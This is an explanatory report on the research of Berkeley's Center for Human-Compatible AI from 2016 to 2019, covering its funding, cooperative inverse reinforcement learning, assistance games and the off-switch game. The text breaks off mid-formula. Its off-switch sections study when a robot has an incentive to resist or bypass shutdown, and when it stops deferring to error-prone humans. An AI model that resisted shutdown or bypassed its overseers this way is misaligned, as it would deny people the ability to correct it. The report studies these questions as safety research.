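# The research of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016–2019

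## How the center began and what it set out to do

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to build artificial intelligence (AI) that benefits people and stays under their control, even if it becomes better than they are at making decisions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, opened the center in August 2016. Over the next three years, its researchers published mathematical models of machines that are uncertain about what people want, ran experiments in which people worked with robots, and attacked trained neural networks to see how they fail. Because CHAI did both theory and experiments, its work is a good test of the common account that early AI safety research split into theorists and experimenters.

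### People and money

Berkeley announced the center on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, a report for the news site Inverse. Russell and his colleague Anca Dragan had already taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI that spring, and the group's first major paper had gone online in June, although Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) dates it to August. Russell told Conn that the research was "in the very early stages" and that he hoped to find good PhD students and postdocs to carry it on.

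Seven other professors with a range of specialties joined him as co-investigators or collaborators. At Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel used machine learning to teach robots physical skills, Dragan designed algorithms for robots that work around people, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths built mathematical models of human thought. At Cornell, Bart Selman worked on automated reasoning and Joseph Halpern on the theory of causation. At Michigan, Michael Wellman applied game theory to markets, and Satinder Singh Baveja studied how machines learn by trial and error.

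Most of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities for the year. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives the amount as $5,555,550 over five years, and CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives the same figure. That comes to about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell estimated a fully funded center could spend in its first year, and far less than the roughly $7 million a year it could spend later. Russell also had roughly $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, but existing projects had claimed most of this or soon would. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for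 a further $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result.

Open Philanthropy funded the center more to build a field than to get any particular result. Its staff expected a center at a major university to draw in researchers who were curious about AI safety, free up time for those already committed to it, and establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks that worried them than any other comparably senior academic they knew of. They gave a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisors. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the first grant.

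The center held its first annual workshop in May 2017 and hired its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Critch, a mathematician, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on the theory of idealized reasoners. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, counted nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 PhD students by September 2020, and reported that workshop attendance had risen from 30 people in 2017 to 90 in 2019. The center still operates in 2026. CHAI's *Our People* lists Mark Nitzberg as executive director and ten faculty members, including everyone from the founding group except Halpern.

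### A robot with two rooms to clean

The center's papers share a small technical vocabulary, which one example can introduce. A household robot stands in a hallway between a dirty kitchen and a dirty bedroom, with enough charge for one trip. Its designer gives it 10 points for a clean kitchen and 6 for a clean bedroom. A rule like this, which assigns a number to each state or action and so defines what the robot should achieve, is called a *reward function*. Suppose the kitchen door sticks, so the robot gets in only half the time, while the bedroom door always opens. Trying the kitchen earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average and trying the bedroom earns 6, so the robot should go to the bedroom even though its designer values a clean kitchen more.

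A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the general form of such a problem. It consists of a set of states (in the hallway, kitchen clean, bedroom clean), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and the earlier history makes no difference. When the choices go on for many steps, solving the MDP means finding a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest expected value of

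R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the robot passes through and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

So far the robot has been able to see everything that matters. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) it can't, so it must act on a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Suppose there is a spill in one of the two rooms, both doors work, and the robot earns 10 points for mopping the right room and nothing for the wrong one. It starts by giving each room a probability of 0.5. Its microphone picks up dripping 80% of the time if the spill is in the kitchen and 20% of the time if it is in the bedroom. If the robot picks up dripping, Bayes' rule gives the kitchen a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, so mopping the kitchen now earns 8 points on average and mopping the bedroom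 earns 2. An action can also be worthwhile just for the information it provides, so the robot may do better to wait for a second reading if that takes little time.

The designer supplies the odds in these two versions. *Reinforcement learning* is for cases where nobody supplies them, though the designer still sets the points. The robot makes a trip every day, collects points, and shifts toward the choice that has earned more on average. In the version with the sticking door, its averages would settle near 5 for the kitchen and 6 for the bedroom after enough trips, and it would end up choosing the bedroom without anyone telling it about the door.

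Conn described the reverse approach, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), as learning a person's goals by observing that person, in the real world or in a simulation. Here the robot is given no points. It observes the resident, who knows about the sticking door and also has time for only one trip, and she tries the kitchen. If she chose the better option for herself, then 0.5 × R(kitchen) must be at least as large as R(bedroom), so a clean kitchen is worth at least twice as much to her as a clean bedroom. This tells the robot only a little about her values, because 10 and 5 fit what she did, and so do 100 and 1, and so do zero and zero, which would mean that she cares about neither room. The inference also depends entirely on the assumption that she chose well. If she walked to the kitchen out of habit, the robot has drawn a false conclusion even though it observed her accurately.

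### The standard model and its replacement

In what Russell calls the *standard model* of AI, a machine pursues a fixed objective, such as maximizing points awarded by its designer, and its builders treat that objective as complete and correct. He objects that it almost never is. CHAI's *Research* states that any first attempt to write human values down as a formula "is bound to be wrong in important ways". In an old illustration of the problem, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. According to a Future of Life Institute profile of his research, Russell said a better machine would have told Midas that he didn't really want everything turned to gold, perhaps just a few objects of his choosing.

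Russell's modern example is social media, where algorithms choose what people read to maximize "engagement". He argues that this has pushed users toward extremes and eroded civility. The progress report gives no measurements for that claim, so the example is more useful as an illustration of a fixed objective than as evidence of the damage. The longer-term worry in CHAI's *About* is that machines more capable than people across a wide range of tasks would find solutions people could not predict, some of which might do irreversible harm.

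The center proposed replacing the standard model with a design in which the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what those preferences are and uses human behavior as the evidence about them. According to Russell, such machines act cautiously, defer to people, let people switch them off, and are provably beneficial under some conditions.

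The example of the two rooms shows how the new plan is supposed to change a robot's behavior. Suppose a baby is asleep in the bedroom and the designer's values of 10 and 6 don't account for it. A standard-model robot vacuums the bedroom because 6 is more than 5, and if the resident reaches for its switch, it counts the interruption only as a loss of 6 points. A robot on the new plan holds a range of possible values for the clean bedroom. If the resident reaches for its switch, that is evidence that the true value is lower than the robot's estimate, perhaps below zero, so stopping may now be the better choice under the robot's own objective.

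Russell also describes the new model as strictly more general than the old one. In the example, the robot becomes a standard-model robot again if its range of possible values shrinks to a single number. The center's first mathematical version of the idea was the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function and only the human knows it. Later papers call games of this kind assistance games.

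Calling a machine "provably beneficial" means there is a proof that people do well if they and the machine fit a certain mathematical description, but the proof cannot show that real people fit it. The third part of the program treats behavior as evidence of preference, so the program depends on how people actually behave, including when they are confused, inconsistent or in a hurry. CHAI recognized this and said that the work must include elements of the social sciences, which helps explain why a psychologist was among the founders.

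At the launch, Open Philanthropy listed equally varied plans. One project would use inverse reinforcement learning to learn human values from many sources, including text and video. Another would study objectives containing terms that a machine can only partly observe or define, such as "health" and "death". Open Philanthropy also expected work on the structure of human values, given that people have limited computing power and contradict themselves, and on conceptual questions such as how to trade one person's interests against another's. The list did not include testing the reliability of trained neural networks, which the center had taken up by 2019.

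Russell put the case to general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which came out in October 2019. The book explains without mathematics what the standard model is, why he thinks it leads to disaster as machines improve, and which research questions the alternative leaves open. According to the progress report, he wanted the book to inform the public without sensationalism and to persuade AI researchers that safety belongs at the center of their own tradition. He also wanted the new model to reach researchers outside the small safety community, so the group sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics.

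### The papers, and the claim they can test

In what follows, *formal work* means research whose main result is a definition, a model or a proof. *Empirical work* means research whose main result is a measurement, whether on simulated agents, trained networks, robots or people. A paper that proves a theorem and then illustrates it with a small simulation is therefore formal, and a paper that writes down an equation to run an experiment is empirical.

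The table lists a selection of the main papers by the date of their first public version, because conference dates can be most of a year later. *Adversarial Policies*, for example, went online in May 2019 and appeared at a conference in 2020. "By" marks a paper dated by its conference instead. The selection draws on the highlights in the progress report, where Russell left out the groups at Cornell and Michigan, so it represents Berkeley better than it represents the whole center.

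| First public version | Paper | Subject | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | A human and a robot with one shared reward function | NeurIPS 2016 |
| 24 November 2016 | *The Off-Switch Game* | When a robot lets a person switch it off | IJCAI 2017 |
| 28 May 2017 | *Should Robots Be Obedient?* | The cost of always following orders | IJCAI 2017 |
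| July 2017 | *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* | A person who teaches and a robot that allows for it | ISRR 2017 |
| By December 2017 | *Inverse Reward Design* | The designer's reward function as evidence | NeurIPS 2017 |
| By December 2018 | *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* | One policy for parties with different beliefs | NeurIPS 2018 |
| February 2019 | *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* | Inferring preferences from a single snapshot | ICLR 2019 |
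| May 2019 | *Adversarial Policies* | Opponents that make trained agents fail | ICLR 2020 |
| October 2019 | *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* | Whether models of people help an agent work with them | NeurIPS 2019 |

CHAI's record can be used to test the claim that early AI safety research divided into two camps, theorists who reasoned about idealized agents and experimenters who worked with actual machine learning systems. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who has spoken at CHAI's seminar, drew this contrast between two ways of thinking about machine learning. In his "Engineering" approach, researchers start from the problems of existing systems and work upward from experiments. In his "Philosophy" approach, researchers think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would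 be implausible with current ones. He wrote that the two approaches mostly make "wildly different predictions" about what the main risks are and how to address them. The historical claim goes further than Steinhardt did, because it also sorts people and institutions. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), by Burden and colleagues, instead divides the field by date, with largely theoretical work before 2014 and a growing amount of empirical work afterward. If the claim about camps holds for CHAI, few of its researchers should have done both formal and empirical work, and its proofs and experiments should have had little influence on each other.

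## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016

The center's first major paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016), formalized Russell's proposal. It defined the CIRL game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a graduate student at Berkeley.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to give a robot its objective. The first is that if a person gets herself a coffee every morning, a robot that adopted her reward function would start getting coffee for itself rather than for her. This flaw is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing reward for the human, so that whatever it learns about her only makes it better at that.

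The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person goes about her task efficiently, as if the robot weren't there. But someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee explains the steps, shows it where the spare coffee is and warns it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what a button does or make a bad first cup under supervision. These interactions don't fit the standard IRL setup, because they aren't an efficient way for her to get a coffee.

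### The elements of the game

A CIRL game consists of:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take those actions in state s;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, where each θ in Θ describes one thing the human might want;
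- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward function, which is the same for both players;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter;
- γ, the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The robot has to choose its actions from the history of states and actions alone, so it can't infer θ from its score.

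The human teaches and the robot learns because they share a reward, not because the rules require it. A robot that knows more about θ earns more reward for the human, so both can benefit when she uses a step to inform it or when it finds out more before acting.

The definition also makes some strong assumptions. It allows only one human, so it can't represent two residents who disagree about which room to clean, and CHAI researchers later needed separate models for several people with different beliefs. θ is drawn at random only once, so the human's preferences can't change during the game. The definition also assumes that the human knows θ exactly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to make a more basic objection, that if some human values have no common scale, the true reward function the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. The robot's uncertainty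 in a CIRL game does not answer this objection, because the robot is uncertain only about which θ in Θ is correct, and there may be no correct θ.

### From two players to one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapted an earlier technique from control theory to show that finding the best pair of policies is much easier in a CIRL game than in the general version of the problem, because the only private information in a CIRL game is θ. In the general version, several players share a goal but each has private information, so each must reason about everything the others might have seen. The known algorithms for this take doubly exponential time, so they are practical only for tiny cases.

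A hypothetical coordinator sees the states and actions but not θ. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the human a table that lists one action for every possible θ. In the house with two dirty rooms, θ might have two possible values, "the kitchen matters more" and "the bedroom matters more". One table lists "go to the kitchen" for the first value and "go to the bedroom" for the second. Another lists "go to the kitchen" for both.

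The human looks up the true θ in her table and acts. The coordinator sees what she did and updates the probability of each θ by Bayes' rule. If she is using the first table, the coordinator learns θ when she goes to the kitchen, but with the second it learns nothing, since she would have gone there whatever θ was.

The coordinator is now a single decision-maker that can only partly observe its world, so its problem is a POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. If the two rooms can each be clean or dirty and we ignore where the players are standing, there are four world states and two values of θ, which makes eight hidden states. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward, so solving the POMDP gives the highest reward the two players could earn together.

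This also explains why the robot needs to remember so little. In any POMDP, the probabilities of the hidden states contain everything in the past that matters for the future, so the same plan is best after any two histories that lead to the same probabilities. In a CIRL game the world state is already visible, so the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

NIPS (2016), the conference now called NeurIPS, published its peer reviews with the paper. One reviewer thought the proof was either wrong or unclear, because the draft had the robot simulate the coordinator even though the coordinator's actions include a table for the human. This objection seems answerable, because the coordinator uses only information that both players have. The robot can therefore work out which table the human is using without knowing which line of it applies.

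But that answer requires the human to use the table the robot thinks she is using. The reduction finds the best that two players can do if they agree on everything before the human sees θ. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. The human can press a red or a blue button, and the robot can fetch a red or a blue object. Both "blue button means blue object" and "blue button means red object" are optimal conventions. If the human follows one and the robot follows the other, the robot fetches the wrong object every time, although each is playing an optimal strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming both players to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality" and left the coordination problem to later work. The theorem therefore describes an upper limit on what a human and a robot can achieve, which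 they may not reach because a robot designer controls only the robot.

### When an expert is a poor teacher

The paper's other main theorem concerns apprenticeship, where the human acts first while the robot observes, and the robot then works alone. Ordinary IRL assumes that the human gives an expert demonstration, taking whichever action earns the most reward on her own turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not always her best choice, even when she knows that the robot is running IRL.

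"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses an example about making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. The human can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. An expert makes two staples, for a reward of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.25. Another of the paper's theorems shows that the robot should act as if θ equaled this average. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92.

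If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1. An expert would do that only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains about 4 overall by slightly misleading the robot about her preferences.

The good teacher should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Two staples followed by 90 more earn 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each always earns 51. These rewards are equal at θ = 41/92, below which she should make two staples. By symmetry, she should make two paperclips above 51/92. The expert makes one of each only at θ = 0.5.

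The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and in this one teaching gains little. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's approach earns 69 and the teacher's earns about 69.27, an improvement of 0.4%. One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different abilities. In this example it does. If the robot had to choose from the same three options as the human, making one of each would never beat making two of whichever item she preferred, and the robot could already infer her preference from the expert's choice. The researchers needed an experiment to find out whether teaching matters more widely.

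### The simulation

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports an experiment using a navigation task on a grid. Some areas of the grid were worth more than others, and the parameter θ set how much. For the first half of each game, the human steered the robot along a path while the robot observed. Then the robot started again from a random square and had to collect as much reward as it could without help. The human and the robot had the same moves, so the experiment is also relevant to the reviewer's question.

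No people took part. A program played the human in one of two ways. As an expert, it maximized reward along the demonstration path. As a teacher, it used an approximate method that the authors had derived from their theory, choosing the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each area, φ_θ is how much time a robot running IRL would expect to see there if θ were the truth, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative. The robot used a standard IRL algorithm in both conditions.

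"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested both versions with 3 reward features and with 10, each time on 500 randomly chosen values of θ. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus the reward it actually collected. The two secondary measures were how far the inferred reward function was from the true one and how far the behavior it implied was from the right behavior. The teacher did better on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant (p < .0001). On the secondary measures, the gap was larger with 3 features than with 10.

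In one example from the paper, the expert walked to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher visited both valuable areas, and the robot inferred a reward function much closer to the true one.

A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected intermediate competence. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behavior, and it also learns less if it expects perfection, because many reward functions share the same optimal path and the human can't show which one is hers.

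The simulation supports the claim that an informative demonstration works better than an efficient one when the learner runs IRL. It doesn't show that people give informative demonstrations, since the simulated teacher knew θ and had been designed around the robot's algorithm. A reviewer complained about the lack of real data, and I think that was fair. The same four authors proved theorems about idealized players and tested a hypothesis under controlled conditions, so they are hard to sort into a formal or an empirical camp. This report counts the paper as formal work because its main results are a definition and proofs.

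*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a different criticism, that an efficient solution to a CIRL game might have the human transmit θ to the robot, after which both could run ordinary reinforcement learning. In the office example she can't do this, because she has only three possible actions and θ can take infinitely many values. If she could type a number, she would send θ, and the rest of the game would be trivial. This doesn't work in real life because people can't write down their own reward functions, but the game removes this difficulty by letting the human see θ.

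### Human models and faster solutions

Fisac and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Griffiths, dropped the assumptions that the human is perfectly rational and that the players have agreed on a strategy. They assumed instead that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning she chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the team's expected total reward after that action and β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

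Since Q includes what the robot will do later, this human teaches whenever teaching is worthwhile. The paper calls her pedagogic, and it calls the robot pragmatic because it interprets her actions knowing that she may be trying to inform it. This is circular, because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the value. The solution is to work backward from the end of the game and find, at each step, a strategy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

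They tested the method on a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. She waits on her second turn. A robot running ordinary IRL learns nothing useful from this and fails to infer the recipe. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup.

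With four possible recipes, the team finished the right meal this often:

| Simulated human | Ordinary IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very noisy) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The differences are large, but in the right-hand column the simulated human behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted. The table shows the potential gain if the model is correct, but a real cook may not be pedagogic in this sense.

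The kitchen was tiny because exact solutions were still impractical. The reduction to a POMDP keeps the number of hidden states low but greatly increases the number of actions, because every table for the human counts as a separate action. If she has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 5¹⁰ tables, or almost 10 million, and a standard solver has to consider them all at each step.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2018) removed this obstacle. A Bellman update is the basic step in solving an MDP or a POMDP, and it calculates the value of acting now from the values of the situations that could come next. The paper's version uses the fact that the human knows everything, including θ. Once the robot's response to each of her possible actions is fixed, her best action for a given θ doesn't depend on what she would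 have done under another θ. The solver can therefore handle each value of θ separately and compare 5 actions for each, which makes 50 comparisons per robot plan instead of 10 million tables. The answer is still optimal. The update also works with imperfect humans, because the solver can replace her best action with a prediction from a model such as Boltzmann rationality.

The robot still has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe the gain over the plain reduction as exponential but consider the calculation too slow for a robot to do while working with someone. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write that the assistance games solved until then, including those of Malik and colleagues, had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, small grids and unrealistic goals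 such as collecting lemons.

### Ten to the power of 400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell and Dragan, tried a much bigger game. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are over 20,000 possible actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The team gains 1 point for each block it correctly places or removes and loses 1 point for each mistake.

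A common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Working with a simulated human, the basic version built a net 0% of the house, and the best of several modified versions built about 7%. The paper's explanation is that an assistant that knows nothing about the plan mostly places blocks in the wrong spots, so it learns early in training to build nothing and never gets past that stage.

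Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves, guided by a neural network. That kind of search requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on her plan. So Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network to also predict which block belongs in each cell of the finished house and what the human will do next. At every step of the search, the program tries an action, samples a human response from its predictions, and scores the result by averaging over the houses she might be building. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or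 break from 200 to 158.

An assistant also needs a realistic human model to train with, and the results on this point count against the older theory. Researchers recorded five people building houses and compared eight models of their behavior. The two models that only maximized reward, one of them close to Boltzmann-rational, were the worst at predicting people's next actions. They also built far too fast, finishing 99% or more of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions best but built just 41% in that time. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which predicted almost as well and reached 75%.

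They then tested the assistant on 16 new participants. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. The imitator was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which is also an early stage in training chatbots. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the human expert 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how well it responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the other misplaced blocks.

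This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved approximately at a scale nobody had managed before, but weaker evidence about learning human values. The experimenters chose θ for the participants, who saw the finished house on their screens as a transparent blueprint and so knew θ exactly, as the theory requires. The program finds a good response to one fixed model of a human rather than solving the full two-player game, and the study tests whether that response also works with real people. The researchers didn't compare the program with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ratings-based training method they hope to replace, because they thought it too hard for people to rate single moves in Minecraft.

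For chatbots, they only sketched a plan. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would train on whole conversations with it, and another model that knew the task would judge the outcome. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user, since deceiving her would not fool the judge. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes similar training, with simulated users whose goals come from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each goal is a language model's summary of its guess at what the original user wanted.

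### Guarantees and their price

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, gave the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the reward. Her preference can change from round to round, which relaxes one of the original assumptions, but the sequence of preferences can't depend on what the players do.

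Even this simple game has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, joint strategies if there are 10 possible preferences and each player has 5 actions. The paper's algorithms avoid searching through them all, and over time the players earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different, are the same.

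The guarantee also requires the human to follow her own algorithm, which plans for both players and rarely changes strategy. People would not follow such an algorithm while building a house. The assistant sees the true reward after every round, unlike the robot in the 2016 game.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac took the opposite approach and looked for games that are easy to solve exactly. They found a class in which the human's first informative action can settle what she wants, so the robot never has to plan through a long period of uncertainty. Their example also shows how badly ordinary IRL can do in a small game. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The person's next block has to go on the side for shape A, but can go on the side or on top for shape B. She wants A, but the robot starts 75% sure that she wants B.

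The person wants A and puts her block on the side. Someone building A would certainly do that, and someone building B would do it half the time, so the robot's probability for A rises from 0.25 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. This is still below one half, so the robot adds a block on top and completes B. Putting her block on top would have been worse, since only B allows it. She can't stop the robot from building the wrong shape, and making it more confident in her competence doesn't help. A pragmatic robot builds A, because it infers that a person who wanted B and was trying to be clear would have put the block on top.

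## The off-switch game and the limits of obedience, 2016–2017

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing raised the possibility of controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". AI researchers later disagreed about whether a machine would allow this. Some thought it would resist only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell summarized this argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled the question as a small mathematical problem and found conditions under which a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

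In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI defined a *corrigible* system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions from CHAI, quotes this definition. Soares and colleagues tried to modify a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, their best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot with a positive reason to keep the switch working.

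### Why an uncertain robot defers

The game is a small relative of the CIRL game. A robot is considering an action that has some value U to a human. The robot wants what is best for her but has only a probability for each possible U. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then either lets it act, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

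A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Averaged over the robot's beliefs, that is E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot has to choose between acting, worth E[U] on average, and switching off, worth 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative. Whatever the action's value U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot would otherwise have acted, the gain equals the average harm the human prevents. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, the gain equals the average benefit of the good actions she allows. Both amounts are above zero as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the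 action is good.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot defers to the human, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 over acting without deferring is the expected harm she prevents, 0.4 × 10.

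A robot that replaced its beliefs about U with their average, 2, would calculate no benefit from asking the human. This shortcut is normally safe, because an agent in a Markov decision process that can't learn more about its reward function behaves the same way whether it uses the average or the full range of possibilities. Here, though, the robot can learn from the human's decision whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value.

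The robot also has to understand that she presses the switch for a reason. If it believes the switch shuts it down at random half the time, regardless of U, then waiting is worth half of 2, or 1, while acting is worth 2, so it acts.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

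Deferring is worth more than the 2 from acting only if e, the person's error rate, is below 0.4, which is also the probability that acting would be a mistake. Above that, the robot acts without deferring. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, as they are here, a robot inclined to act will defer only to someone who makes mistakes less often than it would alone. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would stop deferring once the person erred more than 1% of the time.

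Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is completely certain should defer to a human only if the human is perfectly rational. (Their printed formula for this result swaps its two cases, but the result is correct.) Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and a toddler can't judge its driving, so they thought it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch".

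For adults, they used a Boltzmann-rational human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the reverse of how Fisac and colleagues used the symbol. With β = 5, she allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time but an action worth 1 only 55%. In the example with +10 and −10, her error rate doesn't reach 0.4 until β is about 25.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

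σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

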